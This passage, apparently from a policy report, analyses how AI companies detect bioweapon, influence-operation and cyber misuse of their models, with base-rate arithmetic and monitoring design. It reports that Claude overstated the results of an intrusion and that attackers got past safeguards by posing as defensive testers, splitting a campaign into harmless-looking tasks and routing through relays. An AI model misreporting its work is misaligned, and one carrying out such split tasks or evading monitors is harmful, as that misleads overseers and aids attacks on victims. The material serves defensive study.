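An AI model could read all 10,000 flagged conversations at much lower cost than human reviewers. It also would not start ignoring alarms after 1,000 false ones, which largely removes the human problem that Axelsson described.

However, it cannot change the base rate, and its benefit depends on how many of the classifier's false flags it removes. A model trained on the same examples may be closer to the 20% case than to the 1% case, unless it also has different evidence, such as the user's other conversations. Even then, some cases would remain ambiguous.

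An AI reviewer can still rank the ambiguous cases. Jensen and colleagues recommended using a classifier this way, to score each case instead of giving a yes or no. People can then review the most worrying cases first and stop when they run out of time. In the invented example, the top 0.01% of conversations would be 1,000 reviews and the top 1% would be 100,000. Even if the smaller group included all ten harmful conversations, they would make up only 1% of it, so the order matters more than the cut-off.

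### Searching a smaller population

A company can raise the base rate by searching only part of its traffic. Suppose it selects 10,000 conversations that contain five of the ten harmful ones. The base rate is then 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times higher than before. With the original recall and false positive rate, the detector would flag on average 4.75 harmful conversations and ten harmless ones, for a precision of about 32%.

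This estimate is probably too optimistic. If the selected users are professional biologists, the detector will wrongly flag far more than 0.1% of their conversations. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 500 harmless conversations, and precision would fall below 1%. The search would not cover the other five harmful conversations.

Jonas and Harper accepted that searching for patterns could work in data already known to contain many relevant cases. Taipale quotes an earlier blog post in which Jonas suggested using data mining to set priorities among people with expired US visas. In his example, a virology student from Saudi Arabia might be more interesting to investigators than a games programmer from Japan. The example is uncomfortable for AI monitoring because it treats a nationality and an ordinary subject of study as warning signs. Many innocent people share these traits,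 including some of the virologists the detector already flags too often.

The best published example of narrowing the population to be screened in biological research is Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary science. These results cannot provide a base rate for weapons development. Anthropic did not report how many accounts or conversations it searched, or how many of the 35 efforts had notable dual-use potential. If five did, the search had a precision of 14% for finding dual-use research of concern, but its precision for finding people who intended to build a weapon could still have been zero.

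Anthropic saw its biology cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant dual-use research and routinely bypassing its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

Anthropic also wants to use information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate. Moving those who pass into trusted access programmes could improve precision by removing innocent people from the group the detector screens. If 900 of the 1,000 virologists moved to a vetted service, the detector would produce 1,000 false flags among the remaining users instead of 10,000. Precision would rise from about 0.1% to about 0.9%, provided the weapons developer had not also passed the vetting.

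### An unknown base rate and a disputed definition

Nobody knows how many conversations with AI models are part of an attempt to build a weapon. The figure of 10 in 10 million is an illustration, and other figures give very different results with the same detectors.

| Harmful conversations in 10 million | Precision after the classifier | Precision after a second check that keeps 1% of false flags |
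|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If there were 1,000 harmful conversations, nearly everything on the list produced by the two checks would be correct, but if there were only one, more than 99% of the list would be wrong. A company that does not know roughly how many harmful conversations it has cannot work out its precision from test results alone, although it can estimate precision by reviewing the flagged conversations.

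Reviewers need to agree on what "harmful" means before they can produce that estimate. If it means any request for prohibited weapons content, it covers requests from novelists, curious teenagers and people testing the safeguards. Nearly all of the hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in 2025 might count under this definition. Perhaps none would count if "harmful" covered only requests from people who intend mass murder and could act on the answer.

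Anthropic's five biology cases are just as hard to count. All five would qualify if "harmful" meant that users had evaded the company's controls and done research that could support weapons development, but none would if it required established intent. Two companies using these different definitions could therefore review the same flags and honestly report precisions of 100% and 0%.

The narrow definition is closer to catastrophic misuse but harder to apply. The National Research Council observed that a real threat requires both capability and intent, and that judging intent intrudes on privacy much more than judging capability does. To find out whether a virologist means harm, a company might have to read months of unrelated conversations or look into the person's life outside its service. A company can avoid this by counting requests for dangerous capabilities instead, but such requests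 are much more common than attempted mass murder.

Axelsson described his own base rates as subjective and called for real measurements. After a break-in, a company can examine its computers and often establish what happened. But a conversation about a weapon may have no visible outcome, so even a careful reviewer may never learn whether they judged the user's intent correctly.

Random sampling would avoid relying on a detector's flags, but it is impractical for anything this rare. In the example with ten harmful conversations in 10 million, a random sample of 100,000 would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one.

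## Why methods for influence operations do not transfer easily to biological weapons

AI companies have a much longer published record against influence operations than against biological misuse. They regularly find covert propaganda campaigns and publish the evidence, often naming the organisation responsible. The record is longer partly because propaganda has to reach the public to work, whereas someone developing a biological weapon has strong reasons to keep the work private.

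### How investigators find an influence operation

According to Anthropic, a lead may come from a company's own detection tools, its enforcement staff, an intelligence partner or public sources. In the case OpenAI nicknamed "No Bell", the lead came from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user was writing articles and social media posts about African politics. The user sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions and edits, which they attributed to a manager.

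The posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in countries including Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. Facebook shows the locations of some Pages' administrators, which for this network included Russia and Ukraine. One Page had changed its name from "Farmtown5" to "Kenya Watchtower", which suggests the operators had acquired it from someone else. Meta banned the Pages.

The longer articles appeared on African news websites, many under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. A supposed photograph of him also appeared on the online profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

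The Facebook Pages had little impact. One had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, because news sites had published its articles. The scale has six categories based on how far an operation's content spreads. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform, and by Category Four it has reached mainstream media.

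In a continuing investigation of influence operations, Anthropic found a larger network in which a single Claude account was producing political articles for about 70 fake news websites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

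The operators registered the websites within ten weeks and ran them on shared infrastructure, which allowed investigators to connect them. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little response. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no sign that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

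Much of the evidence of an influence operation can come from outside the AI company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in Russia. OpenAI found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts in Israel.

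OpenAI's models did not produce the articles on the institute's website, but the articles were public, so investigators could read them. They checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 had been copied from other publications. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three, which covers content that spreads across several platforms and shows some signs of a real audience.

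Companies found all of these operations, so the examples show how detection works when it succeeds but not how often it fails. An influence operator who used one account, varied every request and rewrote every post might escape notice too.

### The argument in five premises

The methods in these cases rely on five features of influence operations:

1. They publish their output.
2. They repeat similar tasks.
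3. They coordinate many accounts.
4. They leave evidence that other platforms can confirm.
5. Each post usually does limited harm, so late detection still helps.

A small biological project may have none of these features. One person with an ordinary paid account could ask a few dozen technical questions over several months and tell nobody about the work. If investigators cannot find the kinds of evidence they normally use, a company's success against propaganda is little reason to expect it to detect this person.

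The argument does not rule out other methods. It also applies less strongly to a large research programme, which may have many staff, progress reports and funding applications.

### Output that nobody publishes

Anthropic notes that a social network usually finds an influence operation once its content is circulating, while an AI company may find it earlier, when the operators are still choosing targets and writing the material. The AI company can therefore rely less on published output for its first lead. The operators' requests can make their purpose fairly plain. A user in Kenya told Claude to make political posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. A user in Bangladesh who was producing invented news wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

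Publication matters more when investigators need to confirm a suspicion. In a case that OpenAI called "Fish Food", a user linked to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven posts with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each from a different account. The exact matches showed that the text had left ChatGPT and gave investigators six accounts to examine, though OpenAI could not confirm how the text had reached those accounts.

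Public posts can also show what happened after a model refused to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag, and OpenAI's investigators found small numbers of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

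A refused biological request leaves no public trail of this kind. The user might give up, read scientific papers or switch to another company's model, and the first company would have no way to tell which. In the Takaichi case, it also helped that the user came back with a report, whereas someone working alone has no manager to report to.

Institutional researchers' papers and grant applications can help investigators. A published paper would be most useful for establishing who the researchers are and where they work. It would be much less useful for finding a hidden purpose, because researchers publish only the work they are willing to acknowledge.

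### One person asking different questions

Influence operators often need the same thing many times. The user in Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions in every batch. The user in Kenya asked for exactly 50 posts at a time. In another operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the user loaded the same statement of aims into hundreds of sessions. Anthropic built automated detections from patterns like these to recognise the operators if they returned.

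Someone developing a biological weapon has less reason to repeat similar requests than someone running an influence operation. They might ask about equipment one month, a failed test the next and storage after that, moving on once each problem was solved. The questions would serve the same purpose but share little wording. Some would recur if an experiment kept failing, but students and working scientists also ask repeatedly about failed experiments.

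Repetition does not prove an influence operation either. The user in Kenya applied the same template, word for word, to marketing for retail brands, so investigators still needed the political subject and the instruction to make the posts look spontaneous. The difference from biological weapons is that repetition made it easy for investigators to find material whose purpose they could then identify from its content.

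To adapt this method to biology, a company could look for a sequence of different tasks instead of copies of one task. Specialists would need to describe the stages of a dangerous project, and the company could then use hierarchical summarisation to look for those stages in each user's activity. However, many legitimate projects go through the same stages.

Even when an influence operation has many accounts, most of them may be on other services. Anthropic describes removing a single Claude account in five of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. The LKM network had hundreds of accounts on X but only one on Claude. At the other extreme, the user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

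AI companies can find an influence operation even when only one of their customers is involved, because coordinated accounts elsewhere help them understand what that customer is doing. There can be thousands of these accounts. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports the removal of 5,090 YouTube channels in one month as part of a continuing investigation into a network linked to China. Several other entries in the bulletin concern a single channel, so a large network is not always necessary. But even a single channel is public, and a lone weapons developer may have no comparable public activity.

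### Who could confirm a suspicion

Companies investigating influence operations get a lot of help from other organizations. Anthropic found the operator of a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Google credits leads from Meta and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

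Confirmation from another organisation is most valuable when that organisation reached its conclusion independently, because two companies with different evidence are less likely to make the same mistake. Their agreement counts for less when one acts on the other's tip. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that generated large numbers of short comments. One group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected that group's posts to X accounts that were spreading a false story about stolen ChatGPT data, and X appears to have suspended those accounts independently.

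Even for propaganda, investigators may find no confirmation outside the platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that influence actors were using Gemini, Google's AI model, to write articles and create other material, but that the group had not found this content in public. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with part of "Fish Food". The user had edited proposals for campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found the network's posts online but could not find matching offline activity.

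This suggests that an operation is harder to confirm once it moves off the internet. The most important steps in a biological project take place in a laboratory, where they aren't visible on any social network.

Other organisations might still have relevant records. A company that makes DNA to order knows what its customers have requested, a university knows who uses its laboratories, and a government may have intelligence about a weapons programme. However, an AI company would usually need to identify the user before these organisations could help. Their records would also be harder to interpret than a matching post, since an order for ordinary equipment is also consistent with legitimate research.

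Anthropic had some outside evidence in one of its two toxin cases. International compliance assessments had raised concerns about that class of toxins in the place where the researcher worked, including the use of AI to develop weapons from them. The assessments gave Anthropic more reason to look closely but confirmed nothing about the individual researcher.

Investigators of influence operations can also compare a new case with old ones. The user who described the campaign against Takaichi also mentioned a website that published personal information about Chinese dissidents. OpenAI recognised the site, which it had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

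Biology has no similar collection of confirmed cases. The closest published examples are five from Anthropic, in which the users' intent is unclear. A company therefore has no cases involving known weapons developers to compare with the ones it invents.

### When late detection is too late

Most propaganda posts achieve very little. OpenAI found six "Fish Food" posts on X. One had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same prompt had produced both, so OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Investigators also found several YouTube videos from the campaign against Takaichi, and none had more than four views by late November 2025.

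Anthropic rated eight of its nine operations on the Breakout Scale. It placed one in Category One, three each in Categories Two and Three, and one in Category Four. The highest rating went to the campaign in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its content daily on a local radio station.

Some influence operations can do serious harm even with a small audience. In one that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, operators impersonated a real activist in live conversations. They also built profiles of people inside Iran and grouped them by characteristics including arrest history. Such a profile could endanger someone if the wrong person obtained it. The premise therefore holds for most propaganda posts but not for everything an influence operator does.

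When harm builds up gradually, a company can still prevent some of it by acting late. If an influence operation did equal harm on each of 100 days, stopping it at the end of day 60 would prevent 40% of the harm. For a biological weapon, nearly all the harm would come after its release. A company could prevent all of it by stopping the project the day before release, but might prevent very little by identifying the person the day after, especially if the disease spread between people.

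If a biological weapons project takes months, investigators could discover it slowly and still prevent the whole attack. They would have longer to act than someone trying to stop a false story just before an election. But they would not know how much time remained, and the user would probably not disclose it.

A propagandist needs new material every day, so closing their account cuts off a source of it. A ban does much less against someone who already has the technical advice they need to build a biological weapon. To involve the police, the company needs evidence strong enough to persuade them to act.

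Companies can also learn from influence operations they detect late. The posts from a missed operation may remain online for journalists and researchers to find, and companies can then improve their detectors before the next one. If a company missed a biological weapons project, it might not find out until an attack, when many people could already have died.

### What account and network records can add

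The best reason to doubt that methods for influence operations transfer poorly to biological weapons is that much of an investigator's work has nothing to do with propaganda. Investigators can link accounts and exchange leads with other companies even when there are no public posts or repeated prompts.

Influence operators and biological researchers have also hidden themselves in similar ways. The Iranian users in Anthropic's report registered accounts with foreign phone numbers and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The users in the five biological cases hid their locations too, so a method that finds concealed users in one group should often work for the other.

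Payment details and network data can also help, whatever the customer is writing about. Anthropic describes a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models without permission. The accounts had in common their use of disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that disguised where the traffic came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that AI companies analyse network data from services that combine many accounts.

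Cooperation between companies also transfers to biological weapons cases. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with other affected AI companies and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

Users also reveal who they are in conversation, since anyone who wants a model to write a convincing official report has to supply some of the facts. The Iranian influence operators hid their locations but repeatedly named their institutions and roles. Researchers in the biological cases similarly shared material that showed who was funding or directing their work.

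These methods work well against organised programmes in countries that an AI company does not serve. A platform that supplies dozens of researchers there with access leaves plenty of technical evidence. The argument's first three premises matter less here, because investigators can start with the network and then read what its users are doing.

Account and network records can show that a user is concealing something, but not that they intend to build a weapon. This matters less for influence operations because concealment is usually part of the wrongdoing. When a Russian operator secretly runs a page that claims to be Kenyan news, investigators can establish much of the case by proving who runs it. If they find that a virologist used a relay, they have shown only that the virologist evaded the company's access rules.

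Relays carry many other kinds of traffic. For example, the operators of a fraudulent dating-app network in Anthropic's report also relied on Chinese resale services. Finding a relay therefore narrows the group investigators have to search, but they still have to work out what each customer is doing.

Suppose that half of all weapons developers hide their location and that one in 20 other users does the same. A hidden location is then ten times as common among weapons developers. If 1 in 100,000 accounts belonged to a weapons developer, about 1 in 10,000 accounts with hidden locations would. A hidden location would therefore help narrow the search, but it would be far too weak as evidence to justify an accusation. Searching only these accounts would also miss the half of weapons developers who did not hide their location.

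The person imagined earlier could easily be in that half. They might live in a country the AI company serves, register under their own name, pay with their own bank card and connect from home. The company would then have no second account to link and no suspicious connection to trace. Other companies could not help unless one of them already had a reason to suspect this person. The AI company would have to rely on the conversations, which might look like ordinary biology.

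### Which techniques transfer

The table sorts the main techniques by how well they would carry over to a small biological project.

| Technique | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a named person after an outside tip | Yes | Does not depend on public posts or repeated requests, but someone else has to notice the person first |
| Linking accounts through login, payment and network records | Yes | Works for relays and people with several accounts, but not for one ordinary account |
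| Sharing leads with other AI companies | Yes | Helps when a suspect uses several services and one company already has evidence |
| Identifying users from details they disclose | Yes | Works best for institutional projects, because someone working alone may disclose very little |
| Looking for repeated requests | Needs adaptation | Has to follow one person's different questions over time and compare them with legitimate projects |
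| Building detectors from past cases | Needs adaptation | Has to rely mainly on invented examples and specialist advice |
| Confirming activity with outside organisations | Needs adaptation | Requires help from DNA suppliers, laboratories or governments instead of social networks |
| Matching a model's output to public posts | No | The project may publish nothing |
| Finding accounts that post the same material together | No | One person working privately has no such network |
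| Rating the harm by measuring the audience | No | A weapons project has no audience, and its danger does not depend on having one |
| Correcting missed cases after the harm becomes visible | No | The first visible sign could be an attack |

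## Cyber misuse: many real cases, few catastrophic ones

Cyberattacks usually have victims who can notice them, so AI companies have far more confirmed cases of cyber misuse than of biological misuse. But few of the published cases come close to catastrophic harm. A company that has found hundreds of people using its model for hacking still has to work out which of them, if any, could do damage on a much larger scale.

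### What attackers leave behind

Investigators can often check what malicious code does by running it on an isolated computer, but there is no equally safe way to test a plan for a biological weapon. Attackers also need infrastructure, such as servers for receiving stolen data and web addresses for fake login pages. Anthropic listed internet addresses, malware names and other traces from several of its September 2026 cases, which other organisations can search for on their own networks.

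AI agents provide further evidence because the results of their commands go back to the model. If an attacker has Claude run a command on a victim's computer, Anthropic may be able to tell from the output which organisation the attacker has broken into and what they have taken.

These records can mislead investigators, however. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Anyone relying on Claude's account would overcount successful break-ins. The victims can correct the count from their own records, and security companies such as Microsoft investigate many of the same attackers.

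### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. The team summarised what each account had done, then matched the techniques in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of methods that cyberattackers use. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

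Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, a broad category ranging from code for hijacking other programs to tools for managing accounts automatically. About 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

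Part of this rise is probably real. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network, which attackers usually do after they have broken in, rose by 8.9%. Use for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or installing malware, fell by 8.6%. But Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may also have contributed. If a company gets better at spotting serious intrusions, it will ban more of the people behind them, and its banned accounts will look more dangerous even if attackers have not changed.

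The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of cyber misuse. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed, banned and had enough detail about to analyse their techniques. It therefore leaves out attackers who escaped detection or used only other companies' models. It probably also has too few accounts that Claude's safeguards stopped at the first request, because they would have left little to analyse. Among everyone who misuses Claude for hacking, the share developing malware could be much higher or lower than 67.3%.

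### GTG-1002: the campaign Anthropic found in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic published the case that November.

The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software broke the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and several copies of Claude carried them out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the victim's systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

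Individual tasks would have given a classifier little evidence of misuse, but the campaign as a whole was much more unusual. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests and carried out several operations per second. A real security firm running automated tests might send requests just as quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence of an attack. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen information. Anthropic reports that the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection.

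Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but does not say when the campaign started or how many of the break-ins came before the detection. There were signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for continued spying. If so, banning the Claude accounts would not have removed the intruders from the victims' networks. The victims, some of whom Anthropic notified, would have had to do that themselves.

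### GTG-20006: the Russian campaign of 2026

Anthropic found that another espionage group, GTG-20006, used Claude at every stage of its attacks, from choosing phishing targets to sorting stolen data. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*, Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

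The investigators identified the group's malware, one operator's online name and more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They also found that AI agents were checking whether security products had started to detect the malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Searching for copies of known malicious code works less well against such a group because the code keeps changing. But an AI company can look for the rewriting, which security software on a victim's computer would not detect.

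By the time Anthropic reported the case, the group had stolen email records from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It had also broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to infect the guests' devices.

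Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so this part of the account has some outside support. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed the group or when the group began using Claude. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Monitoring may have cut the campaign short, but the amount of stolen data suggests it did not catch the group early.

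### From ordinary cybercrime to catastrophe

Both espionage campaigns did serious harm, but neither was catastrophic misuse. How close an attack comes to being catastrophic depends on its scale, its target, how much the model does without human direction, and whether it exploits previously unknown vulnerabilities.

| | Ordinary cybercrime | Nearer to catastrophic | Published example that comes closest |
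|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One organisation or a small number | Thousands of systems at once, or losses in the billions of dollars | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group took data from thousands of organisations through one software supplier |
| Target | Data or money | Power, water or financial systems that many people depend on | Criminals linked to the same group claimed that they could control car chargers in an energy company's customers' homes |
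| Autonomy | A person directs each step | The model plans and carries out a whole attack from a broad goal | In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Novelty | Stolen passwords and known flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems | GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, found over a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month |

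OpenAI used three catastrophic scenarios to assess the cyber risks of GPT-6 Astra. One was a "wormable" exploit, which can spread between computers by itself, for widely used software. The others were the disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. These scenarios are catastrophic because of their scale and targets.

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Astra was the company's first model to reach this level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

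Greater autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster, but an attack can be severe without it. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its September report. A detector designed to find only autonomous agents could miss these break-ins. None of the attackers in the report clearly combined all four features in the table.

### Ranking many true cases

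Many cybersecurity flags are correct, unlike in biology, where nearly all of a company's flags may be false. The harder task in cybersecurity is deciding which cases to investigate first.

Suppose a company confirms 1,000 malicious hacking accounts in a year, and one belongs to someone preparing to attack a power grid. The company's detection precision is 100% for cyber misuse but 0.1% for catastrophic misuse. If its investigators can study only 50 of the accounts in depth and pick them at random, they have a 5% chance of picking the grid attacker's account.

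Some traditional signs of a dangerous attacker would not improve these odds much. Guru and colleagues found only weak correlations between an account's risk and the user's technical skill (*r* = 0.28) or the number of techniques used (*r* = 0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

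Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The comparison is partly circular, because the score includes impact, and an attacker who can move around a victim's network is likely to have more impact. Still, if 65 of the 1,000 accounts in the example showed lateral movement and the grid attacker was among them, studying 50 of the 65 would give the company a 77% chance of finding the attacker.

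The same approach could fail badly against someone writing a wormable exploit, who might never enter a victim's network while using the model. GTG-10007, for example, tested exploits on its own copies of security products. In the study, 69% of accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, including malware. If the exploit writer had one of 690 such accounts and the company picked 50 of them at random, it would have about a 7% chance of picking the writer's account.

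Guru and colleagues had cases like this in mind when they chose to add the components of their score instead of multiplying them. In a simplified version where each component runs from 0 to 10, an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a wormable exploit might score 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 9 for potential impact. Multiplying these gives 0 and hides the case, while adding them gives 18. But a fairly ordinary criminal who scores 6 on every component also gets 18.

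A company could break this tie by sending every case with extreme potential impact to an investigator, whatever its total. Anthropic proposed a similar exception in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale adds scores for how much a jailbreak improves on the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total sets a minimum rating between 0 and 4. Anthropic can raise the rating if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one that reveals a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

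Ratings on this scale also change as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would now rate 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects it.

GTG-1002, a spying campaign with a handful of confirmed break-ins, is already at the top of the 100-point scale for accounts, so an attack that cut off a country's electricity could not score higher. To pick out catastrophic cases, a company would need levels that state espionage does not normally reach.

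Investigators may also have to revise their ranking within hours. In one ShinyHunters case, Anthropic found that attackers used a stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The claim about home car chargers came from the same group of extortion cases. If it was true, criminals looking for data to sell had gained some control over physical equipment, and a ranking based on their original aim would have been out of date.

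### Penetration testers and vulnerability researchers

Security professionals make many of the same requests as attackers. Penetration testers break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, and vulnerability researchers look for flaws so that developers can fix them. As with dual-use biology, the text of a request may not show who is asking or why.

A company can check whether a penetration tester has permission, whereas no document can establish a biologist's intentions. The system's owner knows whether they agreed to a test, and there is usually a contract. But a model can't check with the owner in the middle of a conversation, which is why GTG-1002's cover story was useful.

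A record of honest work does not rule out crime either. Anthropic reports that one extortionist claimed to have received "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, evading security software | Block |
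| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some mistaken blocks occur |

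Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and harmless requests as a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software.

Under a more specific rule for vulnerability research, Anthropic tries to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing searches for easier ones. The rule bases the decision on uplift, but the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and Anthropic has to keep moving the boundary as other models improve.

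The blocks can interrupt legitimate work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's safeguards stopped a request in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The notice about the block suggested switching to Sonnet 4, an older and less capable model. Helton applied to the company's verification programme and received approval for dual-use security work a few days later.

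### Monitoring the strongest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some cyber capabilities of their strongest models for vetted users. OpenAI uses the same two-stage monitor for cybersecurity as for biology. For users outside its vetted programme, the system also restricts large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and developing exploits that work in combination.

OpenAI assesses cyber risk across a whole operation or campaign, because a user can combine individually permitted steps into an attack. It also gives its monitors more context when they examine accounts it considers high-risk. This should help with cases like GTG-1002, where the separate tasks looked legitimate, if the monitors can link related tasks.

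The limits on ordinary users are very restrictive for some defensive work. OpenAI tested Astra with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for defenders:

| Task | Completed with standard safeguards | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red teaming, or simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

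Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. In a separate test, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of advanced cyber requests with this access. Before the launch, OpenAI said a group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cyber work, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

Once a user has this kind of access, writing an exploit is a poor warning sign because it is part of the approved work. A monitor has to look for departures from that work, such as an attack on a system the user has no permission to test. OpenAI includes stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope among the risks from trusted users. A company could ask testers to register the systems they may attack, then compare that list with the addresses their AI agents contact. The list would need protection because it would show criminals where to look for weaknesses.

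Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, generally requires participants to let the company retain their data to monitor for misuse. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without retention. The programme prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, extortion and physical damage at every level of access. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, so false positives can occur even with verified testers.

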